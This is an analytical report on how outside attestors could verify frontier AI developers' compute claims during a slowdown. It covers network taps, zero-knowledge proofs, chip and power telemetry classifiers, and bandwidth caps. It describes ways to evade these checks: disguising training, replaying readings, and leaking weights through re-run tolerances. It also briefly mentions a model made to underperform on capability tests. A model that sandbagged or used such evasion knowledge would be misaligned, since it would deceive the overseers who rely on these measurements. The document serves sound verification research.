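2. The developer keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and lists which jobs produced it.
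3. The attestor picks hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to isolated computers in the same building.
4. At least three sets of these computers, from different suppliers, re-run the work. The developer trusts one set, the attestor another and a third party the last.
5. If all the sets agree, they release a short verdict that reveals none of the developer's data.

A match shows that the declared work could account for the recorded traffic. The taps wouldn't stop a secret job from running inside the servers, but the developer would have trouble getting the job's results out without creating traffic it couldn't explain. The developer also couldn't openly serve customers with a secretly trained model, because re-runs of the declared model would give different answers from the recorded ones.

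Nobody has built the whole system, but many of the parts exist. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the tapping device in a few months with fairly cheap parts. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic would take at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

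The taps would be much less effective if re-runs matched only approximately, because the developer could hide information in the differences that the attestor had to tolerate. The paper estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could escape the check. At that rate, a developer that controlled all the text produced by 200,000 chips running at full speed could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage. The design also depends on the cables being the only way for data to leave, so guards and sensors would have to watch for hidden radio links and signals sent through power lines.

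Taps are better suited to inference than to training. A few hundred chips can serve customers with only modest outside traffic, but monitoring a training run may require a perimeter around the entire cluster. The alternative is to tap the links between chips, which carry far more data. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of that traffic, but engineers still have to find out whether taps can work reliably at such speeds.

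### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The attestor then wouldn't need the developer's data or a secure room for re-runs. Cankaya's draft describes a test in which a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is very slow, but the attestor only needs proofs for a sample of requests. A developer with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the attestor could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules.

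Cankaya has since called this version of the draft outdated, because zero-knowledge proofs look practical sooner than expected and less invasive alternatives to network taps seem promising. But the test covered only inference. Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to produce for training, which is what a third party most needs to check when attesting to a slowdown.

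## Telling training from inference by measurement

Proofs and re-runs test computations that the developer has declared. An attestor can also measure the chips, because training and inference use hardware differently. If a job is logged as inference but its hardware use resembles training, the attestor has a reason to investigate further.

### Why the two look different

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to improve the predictions, and software called the optimizer changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token. Training also needs more memory, because the chips have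 to store the gradient and the optimizer's state, which usually includes two running averages for every weight.

In a large training run, many groups of chips usually hold copies of the same model and process different text. They combine their gradients after each step, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. All the groups wait for the slowest one, so thousands of chips work and pause together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power dropping by around 30 percent while the chips exchange data.

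Power draw is less regular during serving than during training. The chips first process a customer's prompt in a short burst of intense arithmetic. They then produce the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast they can read their memory. The serving software adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so power draw follows customer demand and has no steady rhythm.

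A single reading from a chip can't reliably distinguish training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip. In 35 percent of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore built a classifier that follows a chip's readings over time.

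### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

The classifier uses nine readings, taken once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Nvidia chips already produce all nine.

Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 chip-hours of telemetry from nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their 1,404 runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They summarized each 30-second window of readings as 166 numbers, including averages, trends and measures of rhythm. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on these numbers.

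The classifier correctly classified 98.2 percent of windows as training or not. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. The abstract applies the 98.2 percent to the whole collection of runs, while the results section introduces it as a baseline without disguised training. The abstract is probably right, because the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs and so must include nearly all of the 421 that were disguised training.

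The accuracy was measured under fairly favorable conditions. The classifier was tested on new runs, but it had probably been trained on other runs of the same programs, including the disguised ones. All the chips came from Nvidia, and no run used more than eight. The workloads didn't include a service with many simultaneous users, which is what a frontier developer's serving chips mostly run.

New types of Nvidia chip seem to be less of a problem. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the remaining one, its accuracy was at least 99.4 percent whichever model they left out. Accuracy was much lower when they trained it on only one model, especially when that was a consumer chip and they tested it on a data center chip.

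The most important condition is that nobody falsifies the readings. A developer that runs its own data center also controls the monitoring software, so it could replay earlier readings from a real serving job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this by protecting the readings, signing them and proving that the monitoring software is genuine.

### Five rounds against an adversary

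Rahman and Tajdari also acted as both attacker and defender. In each of five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on examples of them. They tried 20 families of disguise in all. In the last round, the attacker could study the inner workings of the previous round's classifier.

| What the classifier faced | How often it detected training |
|---|---|
| Disguises it had learned from | 100% |
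| A new family of disguise, from an attacker without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average; 59% for the hardest family |
| A new family of disguise, from an attacker who had studied the previous classifier | 43% and 87% for the two families tested |

The average is a poor guide to what an attestor would face, because it weights every disguise equally and a developer would choose the one that worked best. The classifier also needs examples of the disguise to get the perfect score in the first row, and an attestor may not have them. However, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the training that the attacker disguised across several chips, even when it hadn't seen the disguise before. Chips that train together have to exchange data, which gives the attacker more to hide. But these tests involved at most eight chips in one computer, and a frontier run uses thousands of computers.

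### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of the windows an attestor observes are training, and that the classifier makes errors 1.8 percent of the time on both training and other work:

| | Training | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows observed | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Windows flagged | 982 | 1,782 | 2,764 |

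Only 982 of the 2,764 flagged windows, about 36 percent, are training. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari actually measured, the share is about 25 percent, because their classifier wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of non-training work.

The 1 percent should be the share of training within work the developer has declared as something else, since nobody needs a classifier to find declared training. At an honest developer, that share would be zero and every flag would be false. A cluster of 100,000 chips produces 288 million 30-second windows a day, so an error rate of 1.8 percent would mean about 5 million false flags a day.

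Waiting for several flags in a row would help, but perhaps not much, because a serving job that looks like training for 30 seconds may well look like it all day. Three false flags in a row would be as rare as about one in 170,000 tries only if errors were independent. The attestor should therefore count flagged jobs rather than flagged windows, and measure the error rate for whole jobs.

A window without a flag is also evidence. In the example, the lack of a flag lowers the chance that the window contains training from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. If the developer uses a disguise that the classifier detects only 43 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent. An attestor therefore can't treat a lack of flags as proof that a capable developer is complying.

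### What an attestor could do with the flags

The attestor can best use flags to choose which jobs to examine. It could draw half of its sample from flagged jobs and the other half at random, so that a developer that fooled the classifier would still risk a check. The attestor should report what it finds in a flagged job's records and re-runs, not the flag itself.

Flags might also help to estimate how much training took place overall, even if individual flags are unreliable:

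share of training = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.764 − 1.8) ÷ (98.2 − 1.8), or 1 percent, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on knowing the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 2.8 percent, the same number of flags would be consistent with no training. The formula therefore works better for checking a large reported share than for detecting a small hidden one.

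### Readings from outside the chip

An attestor can avoid relying on the developer's software by attaching its own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update, which uses memory more than the arithmetic units and causes a brief dip in power.

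Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. An added rule for detecting the dip raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 percent. These results are promising, but clamping a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be a major installation project, and someone would have to guard the probes.

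A few meters on a data center's main power supply would be much simpler. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that looks for the one-second training cycle in simulated power readings and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second. The strongest disguise they found hid 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but the method still detected 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small training test, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

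In the simulation, one large run used most of the power and the declared alternative was inference. A developer that had slowed down would probably still be training smaller models, which produces similar cycles in power use. Some large batches of inference might too. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the cycle, and a data center might install them just to protect the electricity grid.

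Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place, which an attestor needs to know for a FLOP limit. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, it could miss 116 percent of the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, a figure that can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster format. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent.

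### Comparing the readings with the declared work

The developer has already declared what each chip is doing, so an attestor doesn't have to recognize every kind of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they can record the readings that approved work produces on the developer's own chips. Afterwards, they would only need to check whether new readings match those.

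In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on one H200 with a very small model of 168 million weights. His detector learned only from recordings of serving and idle time. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

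An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector reacted just as strongly to work unrelated to AI and to a training program that discarded all its updates. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. This suits an attestor well, because the attestor needs to know whether the developer's log is accurate.

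The method depends on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When he mixed training into them, the detector could miss hidden training while raising no alarms during declared work. An attestor would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the detector still catches it. It would also need recordings from several days, because in one test a detector based on a short recording from a single day raised alarms on 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A developer that serves many models and updates them often would need many more recordings than Kimpson made.

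### Runs split into pieces

Recognizing training on one group of chips doesn't reveal the size of the whole run, which the developer may have divided among several clusters or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist propose a way to connect the parts of a divided run. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies record the size, speed and network traffic of each workload. The companies would also verify their customers' identities and report large workloads to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months, because one that took three years or more would be out of date.

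One proposed method first compares each workload's total operations, operations per second and network bandwidth with three thresholds. A workload that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, the first threshold would be 10²⁴, so that the method still flags the pieces of a divided run. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious workloads, including those that ran one after another and those that exchanged a lot of data while running at the same time. If the total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, an inspector investigates.

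Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training run by adding fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. The argument is persuasive, but the method would raise many false alarms. The 512 serving chips in the earlier example could theoretically perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so they would count as "potentially training" even if they were used only for inference. A frontier developer would probably exceed the thresholds all the time. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few companies can afford frontier training that inspecting them all would be manageable. Their method is therefore more useful for finding an unknown developer than for telling training from inference at a known one.

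Seferis and Fist say their method fails if the parts of a run hardly need to communicate. Researchers have been reducing how much communication training needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronized the participating computers only once every 38 minutes. Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real workloads, so its error rates are unknown. An attestor with access to the developer's files would have more direct evidence of a run split into successive jobs, since each job has to load the checkpoint that the previous one saved.

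### Limiting the links between chips

A developer could also limit the network links of its serving chips, as it might for its spare chips, so that they couldn't take part in a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. One puts a fixed set of chips in a pod, with fast connections inside it and very slow ones to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or on their total bandwidth.

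Pods take advantage of the large difference in size between text and gradients. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through an example with pods of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights:

| Traffic in or out of one pod | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Gradients, in ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Gradients, if new methods cut the traffic 10,000-fold | 13.1 megabytes |
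| Proposed cap | 125 kilobytes |
| Text, when serving customers | 85 kilobytes |

The cap lets customers' text through but would make even the form of training that needs less bandwidth about 100 times slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that network limits are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now run on a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The example already allows for a reduction 100 times greater than that, so the warning is a reason to revise the cap regularly rather than abandon it.

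An attestor could verify the cap by inspecting the network equipment and watching it with cameras, without seeing any code or weights. If the slowed-down developer in Larsen and Dean's example served all of its customers from capped pods, the attestor could focus on the other half of the cluster.

The cap has drawbacks. Loading the Llama model through it would take about 75 days, so the pods would need a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours, and the attestor would have to monitor what passed through that connection. The cap would also be too low for services that produce images or video. Each pod could still train a small model, or generate training data for a larger one. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s can perform about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, or 4 percent of the limit in the sample opinion. The developer could also train separate parts of a model on many pods and combine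 them later, although nobody has shown that this works well for frontier models.

### Testing on a production cluster

None of these studies used a production cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's largest runs used eight chips, and both current-probe experiments used a single H200. The power-supply study used simulated data, and the bandwidth cap is a calculation based on one model from 2024.

The false-alarm rate is probably the most urgent thing to measure at scale. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is impressive for a single chip, but would mean about 270,000 a day on a cluster of 100,000 chips. To limit them to ten a day, the detector could raise no more than one per 240,000 chip-hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without a false alarm, or three days on 10,000 chips. The test would have to be longer if one event, such as a software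 update, could set off many alarms at once.

A test of a detector that tells training from inference would need accurately labeled jobs from a real mix of work, including services with fluctuating demand, small experiments and the training that follows pretraining. The detector would need separate tests on each type of chip the developer uses. A separate team should try to hide training, with time to adapt to the detector, and the testers should report how much each disguise slowed the training.

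Frontier developers have clusters of the right size but may not want to share labeled records. A publicly funded cluster might be easier to start with. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and researchers have used it to train an open model called Apertus. Its operators could publish telemetry from known jobs and let outside teams try to identify the jobs from it. The results would still need checking at a frontier developer, whose software and mix of jobs could be quite different.

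## Inference that feeds training, and research that is hard to label

An attestor couldn't tell whether a developer had slowed down just by distinguishing training from inference, even if it never confused the two. The distinction combines two questions: what operation the chips performed, and what the work was for. The answers agree for pretraining a frontier model, which changes weights to make a better model, and for answering a customer, which does neither. But developers also run a lot of inference whose output improves the next model, and some of their training, such as training a classifier to catch misuse, makes no model more capable.

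### Seven hard cases

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating one is ordinary inference. It takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, but chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. At the utilization assumed earlier, 10 percent for generating text and 40 percent for training, rollouts would take 57 percent of the chip-hours in a run that trained once on every rollout. If the developer trained on only the best quarter of them, the share would be 84 percent. An attestor who classified chip-hours by operation would therefore count most of this training run as inference. The best clue is where the weights come from, because chips that generate rollouts keep loading new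 weights from the training job, while chips that serve users can keep the same weights for weeks.

Synthetic data generation is harder to spot. When the research team in the earlier example sent prompts to the 512 serving chips at night, the chips did the same work they did for customers during the day. The difference appears only when a training job reads the file of answers, which may be months later.

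In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the compute counted for the student should include the compute used to train the teacher. They point out that DeepSeek's reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model left out R1, the stronger model it had used as a teacher. The purpose of distillation can also be unclear. A student that is cheaper than the developer's existing models but no more capable may simply be a product for customers, but it becomes a research tool if the developer uses it to generate rollouts.

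A conversation can give the customer an answer and the developer training material. Larsen and Dean's "trained on" category also includes conversations that the developer paraphrases before training on them. An attestor who searched the training data for exact copies of customers' text would miss these, and would need the script that built the dataset to find them. Some customers may also be working for the developer. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside company could generate data or rollouts on the developer's public service and send back the graded results. Lifland raises a similar concern about AI research done on public models and then brought back into the company, and adds that a developer could use other companies' models for its own research. Checking payments for data and model access would help an attestor find such arrangements.

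Coding agents are a growing problem for classification. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D made up about 12 percent of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An agent could fix a billing page and then speed up the training code, using the same chips and key. To separate the two tasks, an attestor would have to read the agent's transcripts and follow the jobs it started.

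An evaluation can also serve two purposes. Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt tests for national security risks, but would count the rounds of training and testing that a developer uses to arrive at the best version of its model. A developer could use the same set of biology questions for both, so the attestor has to find out how the developer used the scores.

The hardest case is safety research that also improves capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt an activity only if the developer undertook it purely to reduce risks to society and it did not also make models more capable. Because developers might present capabilities work as safety work, they would also have to give a detailed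 justification that an auditor could check.

| Work | Label from measuring the chips | Label from purpose | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Inference | Training a model | Log of new weights arriving from a training job |
| Synthetic data generation | Inference | Training a later model | List of the jobs that read the output files |
| Distillation | Inference for the teacher, training for the student | A cheaper product or a research tool | Source of the student's data, and how the developer used the student |
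| Customer conversations later used for training | Inference | Customer service and capabilities R&D | Request log, compared with the script that built the dataset |
| Internal coding agents | Inference | Whatever the code is for | Transcripts and links to the jobs they started |
| Evaluations | Mostly inference | Safety testing or choosing the best version | Decisions that relied on the scores |
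| Safety research that improves capabilities | Either | Both | Code, results and any later use in frontier models |

### Three ways to draw the line

A developer could report its compute by operation, by user or by effect on capabilities. The choice makes a large difference, as an invented developer's use of its chips over 14 days illustrates:

| Use | Share of compute | Changes weights | Internal user | Improves capabilities |
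|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities training and experiments | 31% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training for safety research only | 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollouts | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data generation | 6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agents, AI research | 6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agents, other work | 2% | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluations to choose the best version | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
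| Safety evaluations | 2% | No | Yes | No |
| Customer service, later used for training | 2% | No | No | Yes |
| Other customer service | 29% | No | No | No |
| Idle | 7% | No | No | No |
| **Total of the "yes" rows** | | **34%** | **62%** | **57%** |

The operation is the easiest of the three to measure and to game. If the developer moved 10 percentage points from training to synthetic data generation, the first total would fall to 24 percent and the other two wouldn't change. Cankaya doubts that countries such as the US and China could rely on totals of this kind, including the ratio of training to inference.

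Sorting by user catches rollouts, synthetic data and coding agents without anyone having to judge a project's purpose. The attestor can identify the users by checking accounts and payments. But this method counts a safety evaluation the same as a frontier training run, so a developer that cut its safety research would appear to have slowed down. It also rewards outsourcing. If a friendly company took over the synthetic data generation as a paying customer, the internal total would fall to 56 percent, even though the developer would still get the data.

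A rival cares most about how a project affects capabilities, but reviewers have to use their judgment to assess that effect. Larsen and Dean argue that the exact definition of the capabilities category isn't very important as long as a developer can't greatly improve capabilities with internal compute that falls outside it. That makes the reviewers' job easier, since they can concentrate on projects that might produce large gains and worry less about borderline ones.

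An attestor could use the total by user to limit the error that wrong labels can cause. In the example, capabilities work can't exceed 64 percent of compute: the 62 percent for internal users plus the 2 percent that serves customers and also feeds training. This limit holds even if reviewers misclassify every internal project, provided the attestor has found all the customer traffic that is used as training data.

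### Certifying that chips only run inference

Most of these judgments would be unnecessary for chips that were allowed only to run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes how an inspector might check this by re-running a sample of the requests or asking for zero-knowledge proofs. The inspector would also have to account for undeclared computation. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists inference-only use among the claims that developers could one day prove.

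Under such a rule, the attestor works from a list of permitted models, and any change to a model's weights is a violation regardless of its purpose. Nobody has to decide which jobs belong to the same training run or add up their FLOP. The rule would also make a training pause cheaper. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better verification would let operators turn them back on. They could then earn money from customers during the pause.

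The technology for proving which model produced an answer is improving. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system based on a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. A company commits to a model in advance and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

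Lui objects to placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, though she does not consider it useless. She sees growing interest in prioritizing it, including in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, which would verify inference first and training later. The alternative is checking that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui thinks this is arguably harder technically, but it would allow some training to continue. She does not recommend rushing into it either.

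Her caution seems right for the slowdowns that developers have announced so far. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed particular kinds of training, and neither is known to have promised to stop changing weights entirely. An inference-only certificate for all of either company's compute would probably be false, but a certificate could still cover part of it. In Larsen and Dean's example of a developer that has slowed down, customer service and safeguard classifiers use 62 percent of compute, and an attestor could certify those chips as inference-only. The 30 percent used for R&D would need other checks.

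The certificate would also not show what happened to the answers. The AI Futures Project considers a stricter rule, requiring developers to spend all their compute serving outside customers, and still finds two gaps. A developer could generate training data early and save it for later, and its staff could keep finding ways to make inference more efficient. The stockpile could be large, since the 128-chip pod in the earlier example had text traffic of 85 kilobytes a second, or about 660 gigabytes over 90 days. If the developer saved that text and trained on it after the pause, every proof of inference would still be valid.

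An attestor could partly close this gap by checking who received the answers and comparing later training data with the request logs. The developer would have to keep those logs until training resumed. It would also have to agree beforehand to let the attestor return after the pause, because by then the developer might no longer have much reason to cooperate.

### Publishing safety work so that nobody has to judge it

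Inference-only rules don't settle how to treat safety research, because much of it involves training models. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty separating it from capabilities research, because developers know far more about their own projects than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. The group therefore proposed that developers publish the work done with a required safety share of their compute, as described earlier. They could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

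The proposal tries to discourage cheating by giving competitors access to the results. For a developer with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, the initial safety share of 5 percent comes to 219 million chip-hours a year. At $4 per chip-hour, a developer that used this share for capabilities research would be giving competitors about $876 million of work a year.

A head start could weaken this incentive. If publication took six months, the developer could use a discovery in its next model before competitors had read about it. The rule would therefore need a short deadline, and the attestor would have to compare the date of each result with its publication date.

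Publication also has drawbacks. Each exemption described earlier requires the auditor to judge whether the hidden material contains capabilities progress, which restores some of the judgment that publication was supposed to replace. Some safety results, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish immediately. Any capabilities insights in the published work will also help developers that have not slowed down.

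No one knows how much published safety research advances capabilities. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project in effect counted an hour of published safety research as a fifth of an hour of capabilities research. If the true figure were half an hour, the effective capabilities share under the group's plan would be 17.5 percent instead of 10.

The AI Futures Project considers another approach to be competitive with publishing the research. Auditors would keep the research private, verify that it was safety research, and estimate how much the developer would gain by applying any capabilities insights to its frontier models. The government would adjust the required safety share accordingly. This would protect secrets, but auditors would have to predict the research's value as well as label it. I would be surprised if anyone could do that to the standard of reasonable assurance.

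Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track. The company has published an early estimate, reported by EconoTimes, that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute in the same July week. Larsen and Dean's invented developer has almost the same ratio before its slowdown, with 4 percent of all compute in non-capabilities R&D and 64 percent in capabilities R&D. Such figures can be compared between companies only if the companies treat mixed research in the same way.

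### Whether a lower share means slower progress

Even a perfectly classified share measures what goes into research, and a rival wants to know how fast the models are improving. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the connection, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

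Software progress here means better algorithms and methods. Labor includes work by people and AI systems, and R&D compute is the compute they use to test ideas. Doubling R&D compute alone raises the pace of software progress by 37 percent, while doubling both labor and R&D compute doubles it.

In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities R&D falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. If labor and total compute stay the same, the new pace is:

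(19 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

The developer gives up 70 percent of its research compute but keeps 58 percent of its former pace. An error in the audit would not change this result much. If the true share after the cut were 25 percent, six points higher than reported, the pace would be 66 percent of what it was.

The assumption of fixed labor is more doubtful. Labor would have to increase 2.7-fold to cancel the cut, and AI assistance might eventually provide that. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.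 Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli argues that METR's figure gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to give them proportionally more compute to test their extra ideas. In the model, labor would then account for 55 percent of the combined gain and compute for 45 percent, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 to 44 percent. This assumes that the developer can get the extra compute without paying much more for each chip-hour. If Tadepalli is right, limits on R&D compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

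A cap would also reduce research labor directly, because coding agents run on the same chips. If agents did half the research labor and their work fell in proportion to R&D compute, the pace would drop to 46 percent. If they did all of it, the pace would drop to 30 percent. More efficient agents would make the drop smaller.

The exponent for compute is uncertain too. With labor fixed, the cut would leave 69 percent of the former pace if the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.45, and 48 percent if it were 0.6. Nobody has tested either exponent on a cut this large. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. He estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that compute caps alone would restrain such innovation enough. But among the improvements that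 used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so a fixed research budget may cover fewer of them over time.

The developer also chooses what to cut. Suppose its 64 percent consisted of 24 points for large training runs and 40 for experiments. If it stopped the training runs and spent the remaining 19 points on experiments, software progress would continue at 72 percent of its former pace. The developer would then have better methods ready when training resumed, which is the buildup Lifland warned about. A developer could also drop the least productive training first, since Epoch AI notes that training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute.

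Growth in total compute could cancel the cut altogether. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at about 3 times a year. Spending is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because prices change and newer chips do more work for the money. With the capabilities share held at 19 percent and labor fixed, the model gives:

| Yearly growth in total compute | Pace after one year, compared with before the cut | Time until the former pace returns |
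|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | Never |
| 2 times | 79% | 21 months |
| 3 times | 95% | 13 months |
| 4 times | 108% | 10 to 11 months |

The developer would still be moving at 58 percent of the pace it would have reached without the cut, because its research compute would otherwise have grown. Both comparisons are legitimate, but "we have slowed down" could be true under only one of them, so a developer that makes this claim should state which comparison it means.

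*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Under this model, a single cut in compute followed by growth at the old rate would probably delay progress without permanently slowing it.

Given this uncertainty, the AI Futures Project recommends measuring models' capabilities directly, including those of unreleased models. A developer could try to hide its progress by making a model underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and by having AI auditors search the developer's research for signs that the developer trained the model to underperform.

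## How much access each claim requires

Retraining an unreleased model to check whether it underperformed on a test takes far more access than comparing a log with an invoice. A developer can reasonably refuse access that its claim doesn't require, so both sides need to know which claims an attestor could sign with each kind of access. The table uses the hypothetical developer with 4,096 training chips and 512 serving chips. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

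| Access | Strongest sentence the attestor could sign |
|---|---|
| Summary tables from the company | "The figures in the Developer's table add up, and its share for customer service, 36 percent, follows from them." |
| Read access to raw logs and invoices | "The log agrees with the suppliers' invoices for the facilities in Schedule A to within 0.2 percent. Jobs labeled as customer service used 36 percent of the logged chip-hours." |
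| Sampled code, configurations and staff interviews | "In our opinion, 36 percent of the logged chip-hours served customers, in all material respects, under the definitions in Schedule B." |
| Employee-like access to live systems | "In our opinion, no training run at the facilities in Schedule A exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Several administrators acting together might have deceived us." |
| Instruments installed in the data center | "In our opinion, no training run at the facilities in Schedule A exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Readings that the Developer could not alter leave no room for an undeclared run of that size." |

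### The boundaries between the steps

An attestor who sees only tables prepared by the company can check little more than the arithmetic. METR worked mainly from evidence of this kind in its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which it called preliminary. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and METR (2026) added a few tests of its own. The equivalent for compute would be a spreadsheet of chip-hours and a meeting with someone who runs the clusters. If the spreadsheet left out a cluster, the attestor would probably not find out.

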